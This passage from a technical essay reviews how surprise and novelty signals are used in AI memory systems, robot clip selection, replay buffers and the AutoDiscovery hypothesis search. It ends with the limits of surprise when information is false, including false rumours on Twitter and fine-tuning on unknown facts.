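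Removing momentum lowered accuracy on long documents from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing decay instead lowered it to 85.6%. The researchers did not try replacing the surprise signal, for example by writing every token with equal strength. The comparison with rival models does not test it either, because one of the three that never found the fact also learns from an error gradient. The results are evidence that decay, momentum and a deeper memory network help, but they do not show how much surprise contributes.

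Later work has had mixed results with these parts. *Decision Titan* (2026) put Titans' memory into an agent that has to remember instructions in a maze. The agent's peak score was only slightly lower without momentum, and the paper attributes the difference to one under-trained run. *ATLAS* (2025) measured surprise over a whole window of context instead of for the current token. *On Memory* (2025) tried Titans' memory in models that predict the next video frame, where it did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. One reason the paper gives is that the next frame depends mainly on recent frames, whereas Titans keeps surprising ones.

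Google had not released the code when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description, and they had to guess at several details. They tested small versions on three tasks:

- On filling in missing words in news articles, Titans roughly matched a standard model (F1 scores of 0.043 and 0.042) and fell to 0.040 without its memory. All the scores were very low.
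- On predicting which film someone will watch next, the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established recommendation model did slightly better, at 0.45.
- On forecasting temperatures, the memory module alone beat both baselines narrowly, with an error of 0.487 against 0.493 for the better one. The original paper had reported 0.420 on the same data.

They blame Titans' shortfalls on cutting the input into chunks, often of only 32 tokens, which the memory then has to reconnect.

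The last experiment comes closest to testing storage at run time. Only the memory kept learning from new articles, while the rest of the model was frozen. The scores moved only in the fourth decimal place over the first 50 passes, then slowly declined. The memory may have failed because the frozen parts could not adapt to what it stored.

### A robot that saves clips

Gorlo and colleagues built a memory that does have a threshold. Their robot already had a map of objects with descriptions, and they added short video clips of notable moments. A pretrained video model called V-JEPA 2 reduces the latest 64 frames to 1,024 numbers. Its training favours the predictable structure of a scene, which should leave out details such as rustling leaves. For each number, the system keeps the mean and standard deviation of the last 64 values, and in effect predicts that the next value will be like the recent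 ones:

surprise = average over the 1,024 numbers of |new value − recent mean| ÷ recent standard deviation

If the numbers follow a bell curve and vary only as much as usual, the score averages 0.8. Steady noise therefore stops standing out once it has filled the window.

The threshold is the median score plus 1.48 times the median distance from that median. If the median is 0.8 and the median distance is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.95. Using medians keeps a few extreme scores from raising the threshold much. The system saves a clip at each peak above the threshold and merges peaks that are close together. On average it saved 1.28 clips a minute, or 1.7% of all frames.

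For the test, a language model answered questions about seven long recordings from a real robot, such as which hand a person had used to pull a cart. The researchers gave each method of choosing clips the same storage budget and averaged the results of three runs.

| Clips added to the map | Questions right | Error in position | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
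| At fixed intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| At random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| At surprising moments | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

The paper's headline 12% improvement, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, is over the map without clips. Having any clips accounted for 5 of those points, and choosing them by surprise for the other 3.5. Surprising clips improved answers about when something happened, while the other two sets of clips made them worse, perhaps because redundant pictures confused the language model. Gorlo and colleagues did not test a robot that stored everything, so the loss in accuracy from discarding 98% of the frames is unknown.

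They call their score Bayesian surprise, and show that for this simple predictor the KL divergence between its forecasts before and after a frame rises and falls with the frame's surprisal. But the predictor's experience is capped at 64 values, so the robot's Bayesian surprise cannot fall towards zero as the veteran coin-tosser's did. A golf cart that passes every hour can trigger a new clip each time, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

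The same score was also used to find where viewers see one event end and another begin in everyday videos. Its results averaged 0.83 on a scale up to 1, ahead of every earlier method in the comparison, including those trained on labelled examples. On videos of Olympic sports, it averaged 0.42, while the best trained method averaged 0.64. A general video model may not separate the run-up from the jump in a triple jump, though the boundary is obvious to someone who knows the sport.

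### A fast store and a slow one

In a memory like Titans', new writes change the same weights that hold old content, so the system gradually loses what it stops rehearsing. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, separates new writes from old content. A frozen image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a small predictor tries to recover the full list from a partly hidden version. If the predictor's error is above a threshold, the system saves the full list in a fast store, where nothing overwrites it. Periodically, in a phase Mouchon calls sleep, the system replays the fast store to train a simple classifier, the slow store, on a mix of old and new items.

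He tested this on 1,000 kinds of image that arrived in 50 batches of 20, and at the end measured accuracy on the five oldest batches. The figures come from single runs with one of two image models.

| What the system replays | Accuracy on the oldest kinds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% |
| Only the last five batches | 41.2% |
| Three images of each kind | 78.8% |
| Only surprising images, about half of the total | 84.2% |
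| Every image | 83.7% |

Training on all the kinds at once gave 84.4%, so replay prevented nearly all of the classifier's forgetting. With the second image model, which is more prone to interference, replay raised accuracy from 25.9% to 77.2%. Replaying only recent batches was worse than no replay for both models, because rehearsing the new kinds made the models forget the old ones.

The surprise threshold halved storage with no measurable loss in performance, but Mouchon did not compare it with storing a random half. That might have worked as well, since three images of each kind were enough for most of the benefit. He also built a version for conversation, which was taught 50 facts once each and still answered correctly on about 99% of them after its fast store had been emptied into its slow one. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) applies the design to telling speakers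 apart in live audio.

### Surprising items against a random sample

Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car on five kinds of road junction in turn, with a small long-term store of past experiences to rehearse. The car forgot the earlier junctions when the store kept the experiences with the largest prediction errors, but remembered them when the store kept a random sample of everything so far. They explain that surprising experiences are useful for learning because the system has not yet learned them, but for the same reason they are a poor record of what it already knows. Keeping the least surprising experiences did not work well either. Keeping the most surprising ones did relatively well in a similar test with handwritten digits.

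In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result for a language model that learned 15 text tasks in sequence. Their store kept the training examples with the highest average surprisal per token. They call this average "Bayesian surprise", although the formula involves no change of belief. The table gives final accuracy across all the tasks.

| Examples stored | Random, from one running pool | Random, equal share per task | Most surprising, equal share per task |
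|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Giving each task an equal share of the store, filled after training on that task, added 1.7 to 3.3 points. Choosing by surprise added at most 1.5 more, and nothing with the smallest store. The equal shares may also explain part of the disagreement with Isele and Cosgun, whose store had no quotas, so surprising experiences from one junction could crowd out those from another. Hazard and colleagues found a similar problem within tasks. When they scored only each example's label, accuracy fell to 61%, probably because the store filled up with the most surprising categories.

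*Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) adds a safeguard against storing errors. The method scores an item's surprise given what is already in memory, and also its "learnability", meaning how well a simple Bayesian model explains the item after being updated on it. A photo of a dog labelled "cat" is surprising, but if the memory holds many correctly labelled photos of dogs, the label remains improbable even after the update, and the low learnability marks the photo as an outlier.

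### Scoring what people say

An assistant that talks to someone for months has to decide which remarks to remember. A rival system called A-MEM revises its network of notes after every remark, which becomes slow and expensive. Song and Xin (2026), in *D-MEM*, score each remark first:

score = utility × (surprise + 0.4), up to a maximum of 1

The memory system D-MEM scores each remark for surprise and utility. Surprise depends on how similar the remark is to the closest stored note, compared with recent remarks. A language model rates the utility, and the score is zero if the utility is too low. D-MEM skips remarks that score below 0.3, briefly notes those between 0.3 and 0.7, and revises its whole network for the rest. Song and Xin call the score a "reward prediction error", after the dopamine signal. In neuroscience that term means the difference between the reward an animal gets and the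 reward it expected, but D-MEM's score involves no reward.

On a standard test of long conversations, D-MEM scored 37.4 overall and A-MEM 35.9. D-MEM did much better on questions that combine several facts (42.7 against 27.0) but much worse on questions about a single fact (21.6 against 44.7). With a lot of artificial small talk added to the conversations, D-MEM scored 36.9 against 33.6 and used 80% less text processing. However, its filter skipped a larger share of the real remarks (54%) than of the artificial ones (43%). D-MEM also has a better search method and keeps skipped remarks in a temporary buffer, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the filter's scoring.

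Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, use surprise to decide how to revise a belief about the user. Their raw score combines how far a remark is from the beliefs the system recalls and how strongly it contradicts them. They multiply this by the reliability of the recall, which is high when one stored belief matches much better than the others. If the result is 0.2 or less, the system strengthens existing beliefs. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it writes a tentative hypothesis, for example that a coffee drinker may be switching to tea, and the hypothesis needs repeated support to become a fact. Above 0.6, it records the new fact and weakens the old one. With GPT-4.1, the system correctly answered 85.1% of the questions on the same test, compared with 84.0% for the best rival, but here too the systems differ in more than their use of surprise.

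The reliability factor could cause trouble with new topics. If someone mentions a sister for the first time, no stored belief is likely to stand out, so the reliability, and therefore the score, is close to zero. By the formula, the system then treats the remark as agreeing with what it knows. An unedited copy of the conversation still preserves the remark.

Surprisal can also organise a memory without filtering it. *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) uses a language model's surprisal to divide long texts into events, and finds that the divisions match the ones people make.

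### Thresholds and drifting scores

A fixed threshold such as 0.6 is meaningful only if the scores keep the same scale. Mouchon's conversational system treats an object as new when its surprise score is above 0.65 and as partly familiar between 0.35 and 0.65. At first, a new picture scored only 0.39 because his image model gives even unrelated things fairly high similarity scores. As a result, the system began to invent descriptions. After he measured surprise relative to the usual similarity of unrelated things, new pictures scored about 1.0 and known ones about 0.14. The effect of PreCoMem's thresholds depends on how many beliefs it recalls. If it recalls ten and the best match scores nine times as high as each of the others, the reliability is only 0.22, so even the strongest contradiction would stay far below 0.6.

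Other systems use a variable threshold. *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that predicts the next video frame and stores parts of the real one if the error exceeds a set percentile of past errors. *AURA* (2026) trains a small network to decide when a robot should write to memory, and penalizes the write rate only when it exceeds about 15% of steps.

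A percentile rule needs no calibration, but it keeps storing frames when nothing happens. Suppose a robot looks at an empty corridor once a second for eight hours, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of its recent surprise scores. It will store about 1,440 pictures of the corridor, because some frames always score above the others. With a fixed threshold, it could store nothing, and storage could also taper off as the robot's predictions improved, as it should in a novelty filter. But a fixed threshold could fail without warning if someone replaced the camera or the prediction model.

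The right percentile cutoff also depends on the task. In *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026), robots had to remember a colour they had seen earlier, and surprise was measured as the disagreement between successive plans. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, one robot model stored the view it needed in fewer than 20% of attempts and another never did. At the 80th percentile, they stored it in 48% and 85% of attempts, respectively.

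Surprise scores also depend on when an item arrives. Everything is new at the start, so a store that ranked items by their original scores would favour the earliest ones. Song and Xin deal with this by allowing no full revisions during an opening period. Hazard and colleagues tried updating each example's surprise whenever the model rehearsed it, so that well-learned examples would make way for others. This gave an accuracy of 71.4%, slightly lower than the 72.1% they got with the original scores.

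### Repeats and routine facts

Whether a system stores duplicates depends on what it compares a new item with. D-MEM compares each remark with everything in its notes, so a repeated remark scores low even months later. A system that compares each observation with a recent forecast, as the robot with the golf cart does, can store repeats. A single event can also produce duplicates. In *When Plans Change, Remember*, one surprise often lasted several planning steps, and the robot stored nearly the same picture at each step. The paper recommends lowering the threshold and checking that each stored picture looks different from the others.

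Routine facts are a harder problem, because no threshold on surprise can separate the ones someone will need from the ones nobody will. Remarks about a person's job, for instance, are often short and ordinary, and D-MEM scored poorly on single-fact questions largely because it skipped them. The added 0.4 in its formula is meant to protect useful, expected remarks, but a remark with no surprise still needs a utility of 0.75 to reach the threshold of 0.3. Song and Xin suggest lowering the threshold to 0.2, which would reduce the required utility to 0.5, but they have not tested this.

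Another solution is to keep a compact copy of everything and use surprise only to decide what gets more storage or computation. Zhong and colleagues keep an unedited record of the conversation, which is practical for an assistant because text takes up little space. A robot's video takes up far more, so Gorlo and colleagues rely on the map to hold ordinary facts, such as where the doors are, while the clips record what happened.

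## Bayesian surprise measured by a language model on its own beliefs

The memory systems scored observations that had already arrived. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describe AutoDiscovery, a program that uses surprise to choose which questions to ask of a new dataset. The user supplies data but no research question. Agents built on a language model propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and interpret the output. The program then scores the hypothesis by how much the result changed the language model's own belief in it.

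### From yes-or-no answers to bits

Bayesian surprise needs a prior and a posterior, so the program has to get both out of the language model. It does this by asking the same question many times:

1. It asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true.
2. It runs the data analysis.
3. It shows the model the results and asks n more times.
4. It turns the counts of answers into two beta distributions, the kind that described the novice's and the veteran's beliefs about a coin.
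5. It takes the KL divergence from prior to posterior, and counts it only if the average belief has crossed 0.5.

The distributions are

prior = Beta(1 + yes before, 1 + no before)

posterior = Beta(1 + all yes answers, 1 + all no answers)

Suppose n is 10, and the model outputs yes twice before the analysis and nine times after. The prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25, and the posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. The KL divergence is 3.5 bits. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise.

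The 3.5 bits depend on how many answers the program collects. Agarwal and colleagues used 30 answers with GPT-4o and 8 with o4-mini. With the same model, the same finding and the same proportions of yes answers, 30 answers would have given a surprise of 10.9 bits. The formula treats each answer as new evidence, like another coin toss, so extra answers narrow both distributions and move them further apart.

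| Answers each time | Yes before | Yes after | Average belief | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.25 → 0.55 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 27 | 0.22 → 0.55 | 10.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.19 | 1 |

The search therefore uses a score of 1 or 0. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to reward a switch from judging a hypothesis false to judging it true, or the reverse. This score also stays on the same scale whatever n is. The last two rows of the table show its drawback. A model that goes from never answering yes to answering yes nine times in ten scores 0, because its average stops just short of 0.5, while an undecided model that gains a single yes scores 1.

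In February 2026 the developers changed the rule so that the reward is proportional to the size of the shift in average belief, divided by the largest shift the settings allow. The move from 0.08 to 0.45 now scores higher than the move from 0.25 to 0.55, and the undecided model gets very little reward.

### The tree search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, and each new one grows out of the findings on the branch above it. To choose where to grow next, it uses a formula familiar from game-playing programs:

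branch score = share of surprising hypotheses + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) ÷ visits to branch)

With C = 1 and a parent visited 100 times, a branch with 8 surprises in 20 hypotheses scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. A branch with 1 surprise in 5 hypotheses scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the program explores that branch next. The right-hand term works like the count-based bonus given to exploring agents and keeps the search from settling too early on one line of enquiry.

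Agarwal and colleagues tested the search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The number of surprising hypotheses it found was 5% to 29% higher than with simpler strategies, such as proposing each hypothesis independently or always extending the best branch, and it came first on 17 of the 21. With o4-mini in place of GPT-4o, always extending the best branch did as well as the search.

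All of these figures measure how many hypotheses surprised the model, which is what the search was built to maximise. They do not measure whether the hypotheses were valuable.

### Whose surprise?

The human study is the best evidence on that. Agarwal and colleagues recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, and three of them rated each of more than 500 hypotheses in an online survey, taking about a minute per hypothesis. The survey asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis but didn't ask about surprise, so the study presumably counted a surprise when someone's belief disagreed with what the analysis had found.

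Of the findings that AutoDiscovery rated as surprising, 67% also surprised the annotators. When the search was instead rewarded by the model's direct answer to "is this surprising?", the figure was 11%. Asking the model whether a hypothesis was interesting or useful gave 15% and 21%, respectively. Annotators who knew the field well were surprised by 62% of AutoDiscovery's findings.

The annotators also rated how interesting each hypothesis was, and how useful it would be to know whether it was true. The four searches scored almost the same, at 0.73 to 0.76 out of 1 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. A less charitable reading is that searching for surprise produced hypotheses that were more surprising but no more valuable. But the annotators rated the hypotheses without seeing the answers,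 and a question that seems dull can have an important answer.

Surprise also depends on the model's training data. Most of the 21 datasets come from benchmarks that draw on published research. A model trained on the original paper may answer yes nine times both before and after the analysis, which gives a surprise of zero, while a model that wasn't trained on it may go from two to nine, which gives 3.5 bits for the same finding. Agarwal and colleagues say they aim to extend the model's knowledge, which they expect to approach that of human experts. Until it does, the program will sometimes present a specialist with findings she already knows as surprising. Agarwal and colleagues suggest including citations in the calculation.

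Ai2 opened a hosted version to researchers in February 2026, and by late May they had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses. In one example from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), the program tested whether breast cancers with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA have fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would produce. Its average belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. (The 2025 formula could not have produced this number, because it never lifts a neutral prior above 0.75.)

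The clearest success in Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) comes from the economist Sanchaita Hazra, who has also written with the system's developers. She was comparing how academics edit AI-written and human-written abstracts. AutoDiscovery found that authors with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts much more than others did, a pattern she hadn't been looking for and later confirmed independently. Cases like this show that the program can find something real, but because the developer picked them, they don't show how many of the 46,000 hypotheses came to nothing.

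### Are the sampled answers beliefs?

A person who is 75% sure of something and has to answer yes or no will say yes every time. If a language model does the same, 30 answers will make a moderate belief look like certainty. Agarwal and colleagues also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates the belief further because any temperature below 1 raises the probability of the more likely answer. At that setting, a model that gives "true" a probability of 75% would say it about 83% of the time.

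In an experiment on airline routes, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of getting a distribution over destinations from Llama-3.3-70B. Asking the model 300 times to name one destination produced only two different answers, while asking it once to write out probabilities produced 35 destinations.

The developers' February 2026 revision replaces yes and no with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1. It also lets the model decline to answer, which separates a model that has good evidence on both sides from one that has none, since both would otherwise average 0.5.

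Asking a model to state a probability may work better still, at least for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability captures. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

The posterior pools the model's answers from before and after it sees the results, rather than using only the later ones, so its average lies roughly midway between the two. Agarwal and colleagues defend pooling with a test in which GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers dropped to 0.51, as if it had never held a view. Pooling gave 0.74.

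They are right that the model discarded its prior. But if the 50 facts were equally strong, they would cancel out, and Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.96. Pooling is the right update only if the prior deserves exactly as much weight as the new evidence. The developers have since added a setting for the weight of the evidence, which the user must choose.

Other tests give a mixed picture of how models revise beliefs without such help. A Bayesian can't predict which way her own belief will move, because if she could, she would already have moved it. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to test whether a model's reasoning predictably pushes it further towards its initial belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which modern language models failed a version of the same test, and warns that sampled answers make it hard to tell a model's beliefs from sampling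 noise. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely.

### Surprised twice by the same finding

Each new head surprised the veteran coin-tosser less than the last. Surprise does not fade this way in AutoDiscovery, because it takes every prior from the same frozen model. If it finds that income predicts body weight and later tests whether wealth does, the second result can have as much Bayesian surprise as the first.

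Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave experts in neuroscience and social science 50 hypotheses each to judge, along with the five most similar earlier findings. The experts thought earlier findings already bore on 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, and on 8 of the 32 in social science.

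Next, before asking the model for a prior, the program showed it the 25 most similar of its own earlier findings. Runs of 200 hypotheses had averaged 85 surprises, and this removed a net 32 of them, or about 37%. The earlier findings sometimes misled the model and created new surprises, but they removed more than three times as many as they added. Showing the model every earlier finding worked slightly less well and used over eight times as much text.

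Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search, which found almost the same number of genuine surprises as before. The researchers improved it by making the program skip hypotheses on which earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief, prefer hypotheses unlike any tested so far, and discard near-duplicates. Together, these changes raised the number of surprises that survived the updated priors by 31%, about 41 more in a run of 500. Roughly half of that gain came from discarding near-duplicates, which can be done without a theory of surprise.

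They acknowledge that the new rules could also steer the program away from a question that deserves a second look because the evidence conflicts.

### Mistakes that score as discoveries

If a program makes a mistake in its analysis, the result will often contradict the model's prior beliefs, and AutoDiscovery will reward that result. Suppose a sound analysis surprises the model 20% of the time and a faulty one 60% of the time. Faulty analyses will then make up 6% of the surprises if 2% of all analyses are faulty, and 43% if 20% are.

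Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged 98% of the analyses faithful to their plans, which would put the program near the harmless end. But an analysis can follow its plan and still mislead. Most of the program's surprises were shifts from "supported" to "unsupported", where the model expected an effect and the data didn't show one. In one sample output, a regression on 80 brain donors tests whether schooling is linked to how much Alzheimer's damage lowers test scores, and finds no link (p = 0.98). The margin of error is so wide that four more years of schooling could change the loss over three stages of the disease by four points on a 30-point test, in either direction. A model that expected schooling to protect people would be surprised by this result, even though it is too imprecise to count much against that expectation.

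The human study doesn't guard against such mistakes either, because a false result that defies common sense will surprise the annotators as well as the model.

Evidence from other systems suggests that surprising output from an agent is usually wrong. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has agents try to rediscover published findings. Of the claims that didn't match, 76% to 95%, depending on the agent, contradicted the original finding or were unrelated to it, and at most 11% were reasonable alternatives. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that auditing agents caught a discovery program treating all genes whose names start with "CD" as copies of one another, which undermined that round's conclusion.

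Two comparisons test AutoDiscovery against rival systems. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran five systems on 40 datasets. Another language model graded each claim the systems made from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and how much it added beyond a first look at the data.

| System | Support | Value | Claims scoring 4 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 12.3% |
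| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 9.3% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 24.5% |

AutoDiscovery's claims were slightly more valuable than the plain agent's but less well supported, as we would expect if searching for surprising results also turns up mistaken ones. The pattern didn't hold on every group of datasets, however, and each system could run code only 40 times, which limits how much a tree search can explore. StatefulDiscovery also records surprises. If a result departs from what the program predicted while an investigation is still unsettled, the program treats the surprise as a reason to check the work. A surprise can open a new line of enquiry only once the investigation is settled.

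*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests AutoDiscovery on 15 large tables of simulated data with 351 planted causal mechanisms, so the right answers are known. A claim counted as correct only if it gave the right direction and conditions for an effect, and its size to within 10%. AutoDiscovery was right in 21% of its claims and found 38% of the mechanisms. The same language model without the ability to run code scored 18% and 33%, and Claude Code, a general programming agent, scored 31% and 39%. One proposed explanation is that AutoDiscovery favors unexpected correlations over true but predictable causes. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by running AutoDiscovery with a different reward.

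The best system in that test, HypAgent, reached 47% and 51% with a kind of novelty filter that does not use a model's beliefs. Whenever HypAgent accepts a finding, it subtracts that finding's effect from the data and searches what is left. Without this step, it produced 69% more duplicates.

### Five conditions for curiosity

The harshest criticism of this line of work comes from *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which argues that today's language-model agents explore at random and only look curious. Its co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, who first proposed rewarding agents for learning progress. The paper points out that a language model in use is a fixed function from text to next-token probabilities. Raising the temperature or searching a tree of answers changes how a program samples from that function without the model learning anything.

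They set out five conditions:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context window.
- It chooses for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject it has been given, and one that also meets the fifth is curious in an open-ended way. The paper proposes tests for the first four. The test for the second, for example, is whether an agent predicts new responses better after a set of observations than a control agent that never received them.

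Several methods fail at the start. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, for example, is a 2025 training method that gives a model a bonus for the perplexity of its own responses. The bonus measures how unusual the model's writing is, without testing the model against the world. It could also reward noise, as in the noisy-television problem, because a model can raise the perplexity of its responses by writing oddly.

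The best reply is that a frozen model can still learn from its context. Its predictions change as observations accumulate there, and some theorists describe this as a form of Bayesian inference. Elmoznino and colleagues built their curiosity reward for *Mastermind* on this ability. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning in context could meet the first two conditions, but answer that such an agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it forgets what it learned when the context runs out.

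Ordinary software around the model can close both gaps, so it seems to me that the reply is mostly right about frozen weights and the critics are mostly right about the missing loop.

Amayuelas and colleagues' own examples support this. They say that WorldLLM meets the first four conditions, although its weights never change. The system keeps its theories of an environment as written sentences and revises them as evidence comes in.

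They also praise AutoDiscovery, although it too computes its signal from a model's output. The difference is that the model's answers are forecasts, which are then tested against data. Their praise on the second condition looks generous for the 2025 version, whose priors stayed fixed no matter how much the program found. The version that uses its own record comes closer to meeting that condition, because earlier findings moved its forecasts towards the eventual results. They say AutoDiscovery comes closest of the systems they discuss to meeting the fifth condition, since it chooses its own questions, but people still choose the dataset.

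The third condition may be too strict. In the 58-image maze, people kept returning to the random pictures when there was little left to learn there, so under a literal reading of the condition they were not curious.

Other systems choose questions by what a model believes or fails to predict. Chen and colleagues list PiEvo, which picks experiments to reduce uncertainty about a set of scientific principles. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. *CURIO* (2026) addresses the objection about frozen weights most directly by continuing to train the model during the search for better solutions, with a learned curiosity signal added to the task reward. It produced more structurally varied programs than a version trained on the task reward alone, though varied code need not contain new ideas.

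## False, mistaken and planted information

Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and information gain compare a signal with what a learner already believes, and learning progress tracks how well she predicts. None of them measures whether the signal is true. Duersch and Catanach came closest when they rescored a digit-reading program's change of belief after correcting the label, but a filter has to be applied before any correction is available.

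Methods that screen out noise don't screen out widely repeated falsehoods. Reducible loss gives random label errors a low score because nothing in the holdout set predicts them. But a falsehood repeated on thousands of web pages is as predictable as a fact, and if some of those pages are in the holdout set, the others will get a high score.

### One message from five senders

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a museum is closed today, and then a sender tells her that it is closed. If the sender is right 90% of the time, whether the museum is open or closed, Bayes' rule gives "closed" a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and "open" a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so she should now think there is a 50% chance that it is closed. The table repeats the calculation for more and less reliable senders.

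| How often the sender is right | Chance of closure after the message | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 3.21 | 2.64 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.47 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 21% | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The message in every row is the same announcement of closure. It doesn't change the probability of closure if the sender is right half the time, and it lowers that probability if the sender is usually wrong. Bayesian surprise is 37 times smaller for the 70% sender than for the 99% sender.

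The first column holds the woman's assumptions, and the calculation works the same way if they are wrong. If she assumes everyone is right 99% of the time, any false report of closure moves her beliefs by 2.64 bits, and a filter that keeps the items with the most Bayesian surprise will keep it. A sound filter therefore needs to model its sources as well as the world. Bayes' rule allows for this, because the probability of a message under each hypothesis depends partly on the source's reliability. A system that ignores reliability in effect trusts every source equally.

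### Rumours on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tested whether novelty and falsehood go together. The study covered about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. Each chain spread a rumour that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated.

True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false rumour chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Follower counts do not explain the difference, because people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers. After the researchers controlled for followers, activity and account age, the odds of a retweet were about 70% higher for a falsehood.

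To measure novelty, the researchers took about 5,000 people who had passed on rumours and sampled about 25,000 tweets that those people could have seen in the previous 60 days. A topic model, a program that describes a text as a mixture of topics, turned each tweet into a probability distribution over 200 topics. The researchers used KL divergence and two similar measures to compare each rumour's mixture with that of the earlier tweets. False rumours were more novel on all three. At the KL divergence cut-off that best separated the two groups, the share of false rumours above it was 43 percentage points higher than the share of true ones. If those shares were 70% and 27%, for example, a filter that kept only the rumours above the cut-off would turn an even mix of true and false rumours into one that was 72% false.

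Vosoughi and colleagues assume that novel information is more valuable because it helps people make decisions. Their results show why this assumption needs qualifying, since a false rumour can be very novel and lead to a worse decision.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. Replies to false rumours contained more words expressing surprise, which fits that explanation, but they also contained more words expressing disgust, and disgust might make people share things too. The novelty measure also doesn't closely track belief change. It compares the topics of tweets, so "the museum is open" and "the museum is closed" would get nearly the same score.

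The sample also leaves out most ordinary accurate news, because fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts. The researchers had three students check 13,240 more chains that no fact-checker had covered, and falsehood again spread further, but a rumour-detection program had selected these chains. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares on average. Vosoughi and colleagues discount it because it was smaller and mostly predated the rise of false news after 2013.

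### True facts that cause false answers

New information can make a learner less accurate even when it is true. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first asked a model each question many times. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and correct answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its other answers got worse, roughly in a straight line:

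test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × share of examples that were known and learned − 8.3 × share that were unknown and learned

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had reliably known before. When they continued until it had learned every example, that figure dropped to 56%.

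Training on facts that the model sometimes got right worked better than training on any other single type. With early stopping, it gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones. The benefit seems to come from practice at retrieving partly known facts rather than from learning new ones, although the pattern resembles another Wundt curve.

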